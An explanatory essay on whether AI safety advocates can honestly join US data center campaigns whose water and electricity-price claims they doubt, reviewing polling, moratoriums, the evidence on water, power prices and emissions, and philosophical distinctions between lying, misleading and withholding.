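# Honesty when AI safety advocates join data center campaigns whose arguments they reject

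## The campaigns against data centers and why AI safety advocates consider joining them

Data center campaigns try to block, delay or set conditions on the large computing sites that run artificial intelligence (AI) and other online services. In the United States they spread quickly through 2025 and 2026, mostly town by town and county by county, and their public arguments are mainly about water, electricity prices and pollution. Some people want to stop the same data centers because they fear catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Here, an AI safety advocate is someone who campaigns mainly because of that fear.

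Some of these advocates think the campaigns' usual arguments, especially the one about water, are false or minor. If they join anyway, they have to decide what to tell the neighbors they campaign with, and whether keeping quiet about AI is harmless tact or a kind of deception.

### What a data center is and who approves one

A data center houses computing equipment, and the largest kind, called hyperscale, holds thousands of servers. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, by the polling company Gallup, describes sites that cover large areas of land, use a lot of electricity and need substantial water for cooling.

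A data center developer usually needs several approvals. Zoning, the local rules on what owners may build where, gives residents their best chance to intervene, because a project that does not fit the rules needs an exemption, which usually requires a public hearing. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes one such fight in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people. In September 2025, its planning commission considered an exemption for a billion-dollar project, reportedly for Meta. Hundreds of people came to a meeting that normally draws about three. More than a hundred spoke, almost two-thirds of them mentioned water, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township then adopted a six-month moratorium, a legal halt to approving or building data centers, and the backers later withdrew the project.

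Local governments usually adopt a moratorium to give themselves time to rewrite their rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that publishes advice on restricting data centers, recommends at least 180 days and notes that a moratorium in Groton, Connecticut, ended in a ban.

Decisions about water and power involve other offices. A site that cools its machines with water needs a supply from the local utility or a permit to pump its own, and state environmental agencies control many of those permits. Electricity rates are regulated largely by state utility commissions, and a county board has little say over them. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* points out that one new data center can raise bills across a service region, and that a county's moratorium may push the project into a neighboring county. This is a large part of why campaigns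 have moved to the state level.

### How large the opposition has become

Gallup asked Americans about local data centers for the first time in March 2026. Of all respondents, 71% opposed one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, has asked voters the same question four times. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. By May 2026, 71% were opposed, including 55% who were strongly opposed, as Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reported. In the August 2026 round, 75% were opposed, including 61% who were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams.

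Other pollsters have found less opposition than Gallup. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 61% opposed in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March, around the time Gallup found 71%. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a Milltown poll in which only 34% opposed a data center near their home and 38% favored one, though 49% backed a moratorium on new construction. Part of the gap probably comes from how easily people could decline to take a side. More than a quarter of Milltown's respondents did so when asked about a data center near their home, compared with a few percent of Gallup's. The exact level of opposition is therefore uncertain, but both pollsters who repeated their question, Heatmap and Annenberg, recorded a sharp rise.

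Spotlight PA (2026) reported that by June 2026 more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting some 1,500 planned data centers. Heatmap's count of counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned construction passed 530 in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). That count includes bans and restrictions of different kinds, though people sometimes quote it as a number of moratoriums. Lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills by early March. Campaigns also win fairly often. Developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about 40% of the projects that met any, according to a Heatmap tally cited by Understanding AI.

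New York has gone furthest. In June 2026 its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would bar the state's environmental agency for one year from issuing permits for new data centers that can draw 20 megawatts or more of power. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the bill exempts projects already under construction and leaves other state and local approvals alone. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill when, on July 14, she issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year while the agency studies their effects. The order remains in force. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that, as of December 2, the broader bill had not yet reached the governor and supporters were rallying for her to sign it.

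### Why fear of AI leads people to the same buildings

The fear starts from the idea that a machine could do anything the human brain can. Andy Masley, a writer who shares the fear, thinks machines able to do most or all of what a human mind does are likely within his lifetime, and that they could then work in enormous numbers. He sees several ways this could end badly. People could use such systems as weapons, or a small group could use them to lock in a worldwide tyranny. Society could hand more and more decisions to processes that nobody can follow. Or the systems could develop goals of their own and pursue them with little regard for humans. Someone who believes this might want fewer data centers because the most advanced models need huge numbers of chips, which must be housed in buildings with a great deal of power. Those buildings are slow to put up, easy to find and dependent on permits.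 Delaying enough of them, the thinking goes, would give governments and researchers more time to make AI safe.

It is doubtful that local campaigns hold up enough data centers to slow AI progress much, and Masley thinks they do not. Developers go elsewhere. Understanding AI reports that one withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, and even that assumes nobody builds the blocked sites elsewhere. The training runs that worry Masley most happen on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local fight that has stopped one. However, he thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy.

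The better reason to join is political. "Stop the AI Race", a march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, was the largest AI safety protest in US history, and about 200 people came. A zoning meeting in Howell Township drew hundreds, so advocates who want a mass movement can see that data center campaigns already attract crowds. Joining could also help pass a national bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, which would halt data center construction until Congress passes AI legislation. The halt would give residents the pause they want and give advocates a bargaining chip.

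Still, the two groups are awkward allies. Many campaigners' first argument is about water use, a problem that some AI safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated. Some on the left regard talk of extinction as industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk had alienated parts of the labor left. Safety advocates who want campaigners to accept them therefore have an incentive to talk about something other than extinction.

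### The county example

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build a 300-megawatt data center in a county of 40,000 people. Opponents claim in a petition that the project "will drain our wells". Under the plans, it would use 50,000 gallons of water a day, about 0.6% of the county's daily supply of 8 million. Electricity bills would probably rise a little. One resident fears an AI catastrophe and would be glad to see the project fail, but doubts the water claim. A neighbor asks this resident to sign the petition and speak at the public hearing.

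The problem in its exact form needs four things to be true at once:

1. A person supports a data center campaign.
2. The campaign's public case rests on a certain claim.
3. The person rejects the claim, which means believing it false or too weak to justify what the campaign demands.
4. The person's own main reason goes unstated.

If the resident signs, speaks in general terms about protecting the county and never mentions AI, all four conditions hold. The water claim is then a rejected argument for that resident, though the neighbor may believe it. Backing a campaign without saying that AI risk is one's main reason is tacit support, while backing it and saying so is open support.

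Change any one of the four and the ethical question changes with it.

If the resident stays out of the campaign, their position is roughly Masley's. He fears advanced AI, but he rejects the popular claims about water and publishes articles against them. Nobody can accuse him of endorsing an argument he thinks is wrong, but he has had to ask himself whether correcting other people's mistakes does harm if those mistakes are slowing AI down.

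Or suppose the petition is about noise and farmland, the resident finds those complaints fair, and the line about wells appears only on one man's homemade sign. Any sizable campaign contains a few bad arguments, and joining does not normally commit a person to all of them. The resident might still owe it to the man to tell him privately that they disagree, but that is a much smaller matter than signing a petition whose central claim they don't believe.

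The case is different if the resident believes the wells are in danger and also fears AI. A resident who then talks only about the wells is giving one sincere reason and leaving out another, as people often do. If the wells turn out to be fine, the resident's mistake was not checking carefully. Sanders, for example, holds both views and voices both. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he endorses the local officials' warnings about water and electricity costs and adds that these are not the only concerns.

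Finally, the resident might say at the hearing, "I'm here because of AI." The neighbors would then know whom they are working with and could decide what they make of it. But the resident would still have signed a petition that contains a doubtful sentence. Being open about the motive doesn't settle whether a person may help spread a claim they reject.

The resident also rejects some arguments more strongly than others. The resident thinks the claim about wells is probably false. The rise in bills is real but small, so mentioning it to the neighbors is truthful, even though it would never have brought the resident to the hearing.

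### How often this happens

There is little evidence that AI safety groups spread claims about data centers that they reject. Masley writes that "to my knowledge no AI safety group is actually doing this", and that most groups he knows will patiently explain, if asked, why the water claims are a little off. He is not neutral, because he belongs to effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good from which much AI safety work grew, and openly wants it to have a reputation for honesty. But he is well placed to notice, because he spends his time rebutting the water claims. Leading figures in the field who wanted those claims left unchallenged would have reason to approach him, and he reports that nobody senior ever has.

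Critics have accused hidden backers of stirring up opposition to data centers, but the best-known accusations don't identify an AI safety group repeating a water or price claim it disbelieved. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called public distrust of AI manufactured and pointed to research tracing many groups that favor strict AI rules to a handful of wealthy donors. His charge was about money and AI in general. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) recounts two theories that don't involve AI safety groups. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the local opposition, and the investor Gavin Baker suspected a Chinese campaign.

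AI safety advocates who have joined other opponents of the industry have mostly said why they were there. Speakers at the San Francisco march talked about human extinction outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. The draft of the Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists warnings of catastrophe from AI first among its findings, before anything about water. Brad Carson, who runs the AI safety organization Public First Action, openly treated the moratorium as a fallback. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the White House fails to get the limited regulation it wants, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

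The nearest thing to a counterexample is a London-style coalition problem rather than a deception.

On February 28, 2026, the AI safety group Pause AI held a protest in the UK with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction, wrote afterwards that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that he did not want to lend weight to a general dislike of big technology companies. Although he protested alongside people whose arguments he partly rejected, Pause AI marched under its own name.

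Masley's testimony covers what groups promote, so it can't show what individuals leave out. If someone signs a county petition and never mentions AI, a reporter has no evidence of the omission. Tacit support could therefore be common or very rare. The dispute so far is mostly about what advocates should do, and there is very little evidence of how they have acted.

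## Which claims about water, electricity prices and emissions hold up

An advocate can misuse a campaign's argument only if the argument is wrong or weak, so it matters which arguments are. The usual claims about data centers fall into four classes. Some are false. Some describe a real effect that is too small to justify stopping a building. Others are true in some places, depending on the climate, the cooling system or the regional power market. The rest are well supported by evidence and describe enough harm to justify a restriction on their own.

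A claim's class often depends on its wording. "Data centers raise electric bills" and "this data center will raise our electric bills" can belong to different classes, and the same is true of most claims about water.

### Water

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer chip comes out as heat, which a data center has to remove. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs the heat and evaporates outdoors, which takes little electricity but requires a constant supply of new water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and chills it with machinery that works like a refrigerator. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) explains that this takes much less new water but more power. Generating the extra power also uses water, because most power plants boil water to spin turbines and lose some of it.

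Published figures also mix up two quantities. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that never goes back, mostly because it evaporates. Koomey points out in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study that Amazon's cloud business funded, that withdrawing water can leave less for everyone else in the meantime, even if the site later returns it. Still, consumption is usually the better guide to whether a town will run short.

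Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, and that the power plants serving them consumed about 800 billion liters. The total is roughly 630 million gallons a day, of which about 48 million were consumed on site. Masley's total for the same year, which Willison quotes in *The AI water issue is fake*, is 200 to 250 million gallons a day. Most of the gap probably comes from evaporation off hydroelectric reservoirs, which Masley thinks researchers overcount. He says it makes up about two-thirds of the total in similar studies. Subtracting two-thirds from the laboratory's total leaves about 210 million gallons a day, which is within his range.

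Americans consume about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day. Data centers account for between 0.2% and 0.5% of that, and the buildings themselves for less than 0.04%. The claim that "data centers are using up our water" is true nationally, but the share they use is small.

But households get their water from local supplies, not a national one. Ren (2026), in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, told Vermont legislators that data centers' cooling water comes mainly from public water systems that also serve homes. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, Masley estimates that they use about 10% of the county's water. He thinks the county has benefited overall, since it collects about $1.3 billion a year from them in taxes. He may be right, but 10% is still a substantial share.

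In the county example, the plans call for 50,000 gallons a day, which is very little for a 300-megawatt site and implies a closed loop or something like it. Nationally, data centers consumed an average of a little under 0.4 liters of water on site per kilowatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, the site would consume about 700,000 gallons a day at full power, or 9% of the county's supply. So the petition's claim about wells is false under the current plans, but it would need rechecking if the company changed its cooling system. It would also need rechecking if the company meant to pump its own groundwater near somebody's well, because a countywide percentage doesn't show the effect on a single well.

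#### The error in "Empire of AI"

The best-known mistake about data center water use appeared in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao wrote that a data center Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents.

Google's filing gave a rate of 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao divided that by the residents' yearly use, which a government document gave as 5,097,946 liters. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, noticed that this would leave each person about 0.2 liters a day, a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. He suspected that someone had confused liters with cubic meters (1,000 liters each). Hao (2025) checked and confirmed that the document had the wrong unit. The true ratio was 1.045. In the corrected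 book, Hao writes that the data center could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos.

That is still a lot of water, and the two of them still disagree about how much. The 169 liters was the most Google could draw, and companies usually ask for permits that cover their worst day. Masley compared the plan with a Google site in Oregon that had a permit of the same size and used about 20% of it. On that basis he expected the Chilean site to raise demand on the municipal system, which serves about 650,000 people, by 3%. Hao replied that researchers have not agreed on any standard discount, and that companies can ask for more water after they build. Amazon did so in Aragon, Spain, where it requested a 48% increase for three existing data centers and cited hotter weather. Masley's estimate seems to me-->

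 the better guide to an ordinary year, and Hao's the safer one for a drought, which Chile was in at the time.

The book's other error was in a global figure. It said AI would consume 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but that was the researchers' projection for withdrawal. They put consumption at about a tenth of that. Hao corrected this error too.

#### Where local supply was at issue

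Food & Water Watch's *The Top 10 Reasons Data Centers Must be Stopped* (2026) describes the most pointed American case. In one Georgia county, residents reported that their taps ran dry after Meta began building a data center, and water rates there are due to rise 33% in two years, compared with a typical 2% a year. The timing suggests that construction rather than cooling was the cause of the dry taps, if Meta was responsible at all. The complaint about rates is stronger. Masley knows of one place in the country where data centers have raised water bills, also in Georgia. A treatment plant had to be built early because of them, and residents paid for the early construction.

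Food & Water Watch counts about two-thirds of the data centers built since 2022 in water-stressed regions, which adds to the concern. The group also projects that by 2028 cooling data centers nationally could take as much water as 18.5 million households use indoors, which is much harder to believe. Even if each household uses only 100 gallons a day, that is nearly forty times the federal estimate of data centers' on-site water use in 2023, while forecasters expect their electricity use to grow only about two and a half times between 2024 and 2028.

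### Electricity prices

Whether a data center raises its neighbors' bills depends on two effects that pull in opposite directions.

A data center can lower or raise other customers' electricity bills. Much of what a household pays goes toward poles, wires and power plants that cost about the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in such costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, that charge falls to 8 cents. But if serving the data center takes $50 million a year in new lines and plants, and the utility spreads that over everyone, the charge rises to 12 cents.

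The argument is therefore mostly about who pays for the new equipment. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, describes how other customers can end up paying. A data center may pay for its own substation while the utility bills everyone for the bigger lines that supply it. Confidential contracts can give the company a discount that other customers make up. If the data center closes early or never opens, customers may keep paying for power plants built to last 40 years. One analysis in the review found that customers in seven mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers.

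#### The capacity market

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Besides buying electricity, PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, normally three years ahead, and holds an auction in which the highest offer it accepts sets the price for every plant it selects. If the forecast rises and few new plants are built, customers pay more for existing plants too.

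Capacity prices in PJM did rise. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the prices per megawatt-day: $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024, $269.92 for the next year, and between $325 and $334 in each auction since, with a temporary cap holding them down. Power Magazine reported that the latest auction secured only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity, even though high prices should attract new plants. That is less than two buildings like the one in the county example would use.

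PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in that auction to data centers, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in the last four, according to Utility Dive. Much of this is for data centers that haven't been built yet, including $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported. These sums overstate what customers pay because utilities that supply themselves or have private contracts avoid the auction price, as PJM (2026) notes.

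The amounts are modest but noticeable for a household. Forward Kentucky's *Advocates* reported that the July 2025 auction would add $2 to $5 to monthly bills. That auction raised the price by about a fifth, after a ninefold increase the year before.

#### Why the studies disagree

Outside PJM, the evidence looks quite different. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centers lowered household electricity prices by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. They work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose states where power is already cheap, so they used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cable later followed the highways, and data centers followed the cable, so the plan helps predict where data centers went without depending on recent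 electricity prices. Highways also shaped where people and businesses settled. The researchers tried to control for this, but it is hard to be sure they removed all of its effect.

Other studies find small increases. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data Centers* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech paper in which rates rose slightly, on average, after a county got its first data center. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, describes a University of Southern California study in which a first data center added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to local wholesale prices by congesting power lines. If the utility passed on the full increase, a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $2 more each month.

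Much of the disagreement comes from the dates the studies cover. The EPRI data stop in 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity prices reached customers, and Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to much larger AI sites or to a grid that can't add supply cheaply. In 2025, average residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, though Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute this to storms, fuel and aging equipment as well as demand. DeCourcey and Saraswat, writing for the utilities' own trade association, found that data centers had generally not raised rates, but even they made an exception for parts of PJM.

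Forecasts are gloomier, but headlines can overstate them. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* warned of 57% increases in energy bills. The research behind it projected that wholesale costs, which are only part of a bill, would rise by up to 57% in the worst-affected regions by 2030.

The price claim is therefore true in some places, mainly PJM, and may become true in more. In March 2026 the large technology companies pledged at the White House to protect customers from these costs, but PJM's market monitor told Utility Dive that they can't keep the promise under PJM's current rules. Residents can check the claim for their own county by finding out which market it belongs to and whether the utility has a special rate that makes data centers pay for the equipment they need.

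### Emissions and local air pollution

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centers' electricity use in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7% of the US total. It projects that their share will reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, and that they will account for about a third of all growth in electricity demand over those years.

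Data centers' share of US greenhouse gas emissions is smaller than their share of electricity use, because power plants produce only about a quarter of those emissions. Assuming their electricity has average carbon content, data centers caused a little over 1% of national emissions in 2024 and would cause about 3% in 2030 if the rest of the economy stayed as it is. The true figures depend on which plants serve them. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a much higher figure, 44% of power-sector emissions by 2035, but that is a share of what the sector could emit while meeting the US climate target, which is far less than it emits now.

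I would not call growth on this scale minor-->

The emissions argument supports a national rule better than a county ban, because carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a plant releases it. If the developer moves the building to the next county, there is no benefit to the climate.

Local air pollution is different because it falls on the people nearby. Some developers burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran 35 gas turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits, according to AI Now Institute. Food & Water Watch reports that nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, rose by nearly 80% near the site, in a mostly Black and low-income area. Masley, the industry's best-known defender on these questions, agrees that the data center added an unacceptable amount of pollution to communities that already had too much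 and lacked the power to resist. Because he and the industry's fiercest opponents agree about this case, a campaigner can cite it with some confidence, but it doesn't show that a data center running on grid power will pollute the air nearby in the same way.

### Where each side is strongest

Masley is most convincing on water totals. He compares a data center with the farms, factories and towns around it, and he caught an error that the book's author and editors had missed. He is less convincing on electricity. In his conversation with Bateman, he relied on the finding that states with the most new data centers had some of the smallest price increases, and he spoke of bills rising by a dollar a month, but PJM's customers have reason to expect a larger increase.

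AI Now Institute's case is strongest on who pays. Its complaints about cost shifting and secret contracts match much of what Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe, though it goes too far in blaming data centers for higher bills across the country. Its case on water is weaker. Its source for the claim that one data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people is a 2022 web article by Sensorex, a company that makes water sensors.

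Food & Water Watch's claims about specific places, such as Memphis and Georgia, hold up better than its projections of national water use. The Sierra Club's *Stop AI Data Centers*, a campaign toolkit, says a large AI data center can use as much electricity as 50,000 households. If anything, that figure is too low, since the 300-megawatt site in the county example would use as much as about 250,000 households at full power. The toolkit also warns that a data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, but the highest average Masley could find was about 2.7 million, at Google's data center in Iowa. The Sierra Club and Masley largely agree about noise. He counts a constant low hum among the most serious problems data centers cause and thinks cities regulate it badly.

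The resident in the county example can therefore reject the claim about wells and still sincerely argue that electricity bills will rise, as long as they don't make a small increase sound large.

| Typical campaign sentence | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The project will drain our wells" (county example) | False | The plans call for 0.6% of the county's daily supply |
| "One data center could use a thousand times as much water as a town" | False | A unit error; Hao corrected the ratio to about one |
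| "Data centers are using up America's water" | True but small | They account for about 0.2% to 0.5% of national consumption |
| "Blocking this building will protect the climate" | True but small | One site adds little to national emissions, and the developer may build elsewhere |
| "Data centers make water shortages worse" | True in some places | It depends on the cooling system and how scarce water already is |
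| "Data centers raise household electric bills" | True in some places | Costs have risen in PJM; Watten and colleagues found lower prices nationally through 2024 |
| "Data centers are driving up demand for electricity" | True and serious | Smith and colleagues expect their share to reach 11.8% by 2030 |
| "xAI's gas turbines polluted the air in Memphis" | True and serious | Both Food & Water Watch and Masley accept it |

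## Lying, misleading and staying silent as a member of a campaign

The resident in the county example thinks the claim about the wells is probably false, and under the current plans they are right. They can still join the campaign without lying, because people join by turning up, giving money, signing things and making speeches, and only some of these involve saying anything about the wells. To judge these acts, it helps to distinguish between lying, misleading, withholding and bullshit.

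### Lying, misleading, withholding and bullshit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, in which to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending them to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and he has lied even though the comrade turns out to be there. Similarly, if the resident wrote "this will drain our wells" without believing it, that would be a lie even if the company later changed its plans and drained them. A neighbor who sincerely wrote the same words would not have lied, even if the wells stayed full.

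Philosophers dispute two parts of this definition. One is the requirement that a liar intend to deceive. A witness who is afraid of a defendant may give false testimony that nobody will believe, and may not want anyone to believe it. On the traditional definition, that witness isn't lying. Don Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* that several philosophers have recently argued against this requirement. Thomas Carson, for example, says instead that people lie if they guarantee, openly or by implication, that something is true when they don't believe it.

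The other dispute is about how sure the speaker has to be that a statement is false. Carson counts it as a lie if the speaker thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin says that people who have no idea whether something is true also lie if they assert it without qualification. So on either view, the resident can't defend themselves by saying they were never certain about the wells.

Misleading people has a similar result to lying but doesn't require a false statement. Saul (2021) illustrates the difference in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* with two remarks about herself. "I'm an expert on statistics" would be a lie. "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" is true, but would be misleading if she said it to make people think she was an expert.

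The philosopher Paul Grice explained why a true statement can mislead. Conversation is cooperative, so listeners assume that a remark is relevant and work out what the speaker must have meant by it. Suppose the resident truthfully tells the hearing, "My family has drunk from the same well for forty years." Listeners will wrongly conclude that the resident thinks the data center endangers the well and came to the hearing for that reason.

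Misleading, as the term is used here, has to be deliberate. Masley complains about a well-known headline that left hurried readers believing a data center's cooling had dried up its neighbors' taps, when the story was about the building's construction. The editor misled those readers only if the editor intended to give them that false belief.

On the traditional definition, withholding information isn't lying, because the person hasn't stated anything. The exception is when silence is itself a signal. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror was guilty of perjury because he didn't raise his hand in answer to questions, which the court took as a "no". Otherwise, withholding information only leaves the other person uninformed, and not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. On the account in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, deliberate withholding becomes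 deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. This may be the most likely failing of an AI safety advocate in a campaign about water. Someone who joined because of AI doesn't need the water figures to be right, so they have little reason to check them. If they repeat "millions of gallons a day" without wondering whether it is true, they aren't using an argument they reject, because they have never formed a view of it. But they are still asking their neighbors to believe something they couldn't defend.

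Some people hold themselves to a stricter standard than any of these definitions. One such standard appears in *on lies and liars*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write. It counts as lying anything a person communicates, including by omission or misdirection, that predictably makes others more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, another post there, argues that never telling an outright lie is not much of an achievement, because people choose which truths to tell with their own interests in mind. By the first post's standard, the remark about the family well is a lie. An advocate who applies that standard to AI companies would be inconsistent in telling the neighbors that the remark was only misleading.

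### Whether misleading is better than lying

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that deliberately misleading people is no better than lying to them, if everything else is equal. Except in certain very special contexts, someone who feels they must deceive might as well lie. The county example makes this look plausible. The resident's careful wording avoided saying anything false, but a board member who votes against the project because of the family well has the same false belief as one who heard "this will drain our wells", and the resident wanted that result in both cases.

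Barber's *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* sets Saul's argument against Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan offer one reason to think it is. They hold that every lie is a breach of faith, because the speaker asks the listener to rely on their word. Someone who misleads but never lies can still give their word and keep it. If a board member asked, "Do you think your well is in danger?", this resident would have to say no or refuse to answer, while a liar would say yes.

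That is a real difference, but it depends on somebody asking. A neighbor at a kitchen table can easily ask. At a public hearing, speakers usually get a few minutes each and nobody cross-examines them, so listeners have little practical chance to recover the truth. Saul's view is therefore close to right about hearings, even if Shiffrin's is right about conversations.

### When silence about a motive deceives

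Tacit support is harder to judge, because the resident may say nothing misleading and simply not mention AI. One natural view is that silence about a motive deceives only when the audience has a right to expect disclosure or will predictably infer a false motive.

The part about rights explains why some silences are wrong, but it doesn't show that they deceive. Suppose the county requires speakers to name anyone who is paying them, and a paid consultant doesn't. A board member who never thought about who was paying the consultant can fairly complain, because the rule gave the board a right to know. But that board member has no false belief about who pays the consultant, so it would be odd to say that the consultant deceived them.

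The part about false inferences covers too much. A woman might join a church choir purely for the music, knowing that the congregation will assume she believes in God. Few people would call her a deceiver, though they might if she kept quiet because the assumption got her the solos. On the traditional definition, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, and it doesn't require words. Kant's example was packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Silence can deceive too, as long as the silent person is counting on the mistake.

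The resident can test whether staying silent is deceptive by imagining that the neighbors had guessed the real motive. If the silence would still have served its purpose, because the resident is shy or thinks AI has no bearing on a zoning decision, it only withheld information. If a correct guess would have ruined the plan, because the neighbors trust the resident as someone who shares their worry about wells, the silence was deception. A resident who foresees the neighbors' mistake and doesn't much mind it falls in between. Chisholm and Feehan would call that deception too, since they think a person can deceive by letting a false belief stand. It seems fairer to call it careless, though a resident who could correct the mistake in a sentence has a weak excuse for not doing so.

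It is easier to predict that neighbors will mistake an advocate's motive when most of them share one complaint. At the Howell Township meeting, most speakers brought up water, so anyone who talked vaguely about protecting the township would have seemed to be worried about wells too. Neighbors who have a dozen different complaints are less likely to assume they know a stranger's.

Suppose a neighbor asks a resident who joined the campaign because of AI risk, "What got you into this?" Answering "the wells" would be a lie. "I don't like what it would do to the county" may be true, but it misleads if the resident says it to stop the neighbor from wondering further. "I'd rather not go into it" withholds the motive honestly, because the neighbor now knows the resident is holding something back. Whether people in politics owe each other their real reasons when nobody has asked is a larger question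 about sincerity.

#### Silence about the claim itself

The resident can also stay silent while someone else talks about the wells, but people may take the silence for agreement. Sanford Goldberg thinks people in a conversation are entitled to assume by default that anyone who hears a claim and says nothing accepts it. He reasons that conversation is cooperative, and that a person who silently rejects a claim risks leaving the others with false beliefs about the claim and about what that person thinks.

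Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects this. People keep quiet because they are saving their objections for something more important, lack the power to object safely, or come from a culture that discourages open disagreement. Often they are just tired. Others usually can't tell which reason applies. Goldberg treats these cases as exceptions that cancel the default, but Lackey thinks they are too common to count as exceptions.

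Lackey is surely right about a hall of hundreds, where nobody can tell what one silent person thinks about groundwater. Goldberg's view is more convincing when four people meet to approve a leaflet and one asks whether everybody is happy with it. Silence then is much like that of the juror who didn't raise his hand.

### What each way of joining asserts

A campaign is a group, so its claims aren't automatically those of each member. Lackey describes two ways for a group to assert something. Its members can do it together, as when they write a joint article or chant a slogan, or a spokesperson with the authority to speak for the group can do it. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives an example of a spokesperson making someone else's assertion. In 2017 Kevin Lewis, Barack Obama's spokesman, denied that Obama or any White House official had ordered surveillance of a US citizen, and the assertion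 was Obama's.

Lackey argues that a group lies when it states something it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about it, which can include hiding the truth. But it is hard to say what a group believes. Suppose ten people run the county campaign and nine sincerely believe the claim about the wells. If the campaign publishes the claim, it isn't lying, even if the tenth member is the resident. Now suppose all ten doubt the claim but vote to adopt it as the campaign's position. If a group believes whatever its members believe, the campaign lies when it publishes the claim. Some philosophers think instead that a group believes whatever its members have agreed to accept as a group. On that view, the vote might make the statement sincere, which excuses the campaign far too easily.

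Groups can bullshit too. In a case Lackey discusses, an oil company's managers agree to announce that the chemicals they are spraying on a spill are safe, though they haven't checked. A campaign does much the same when it copies water figures from another campaign's leaflet without checking them.

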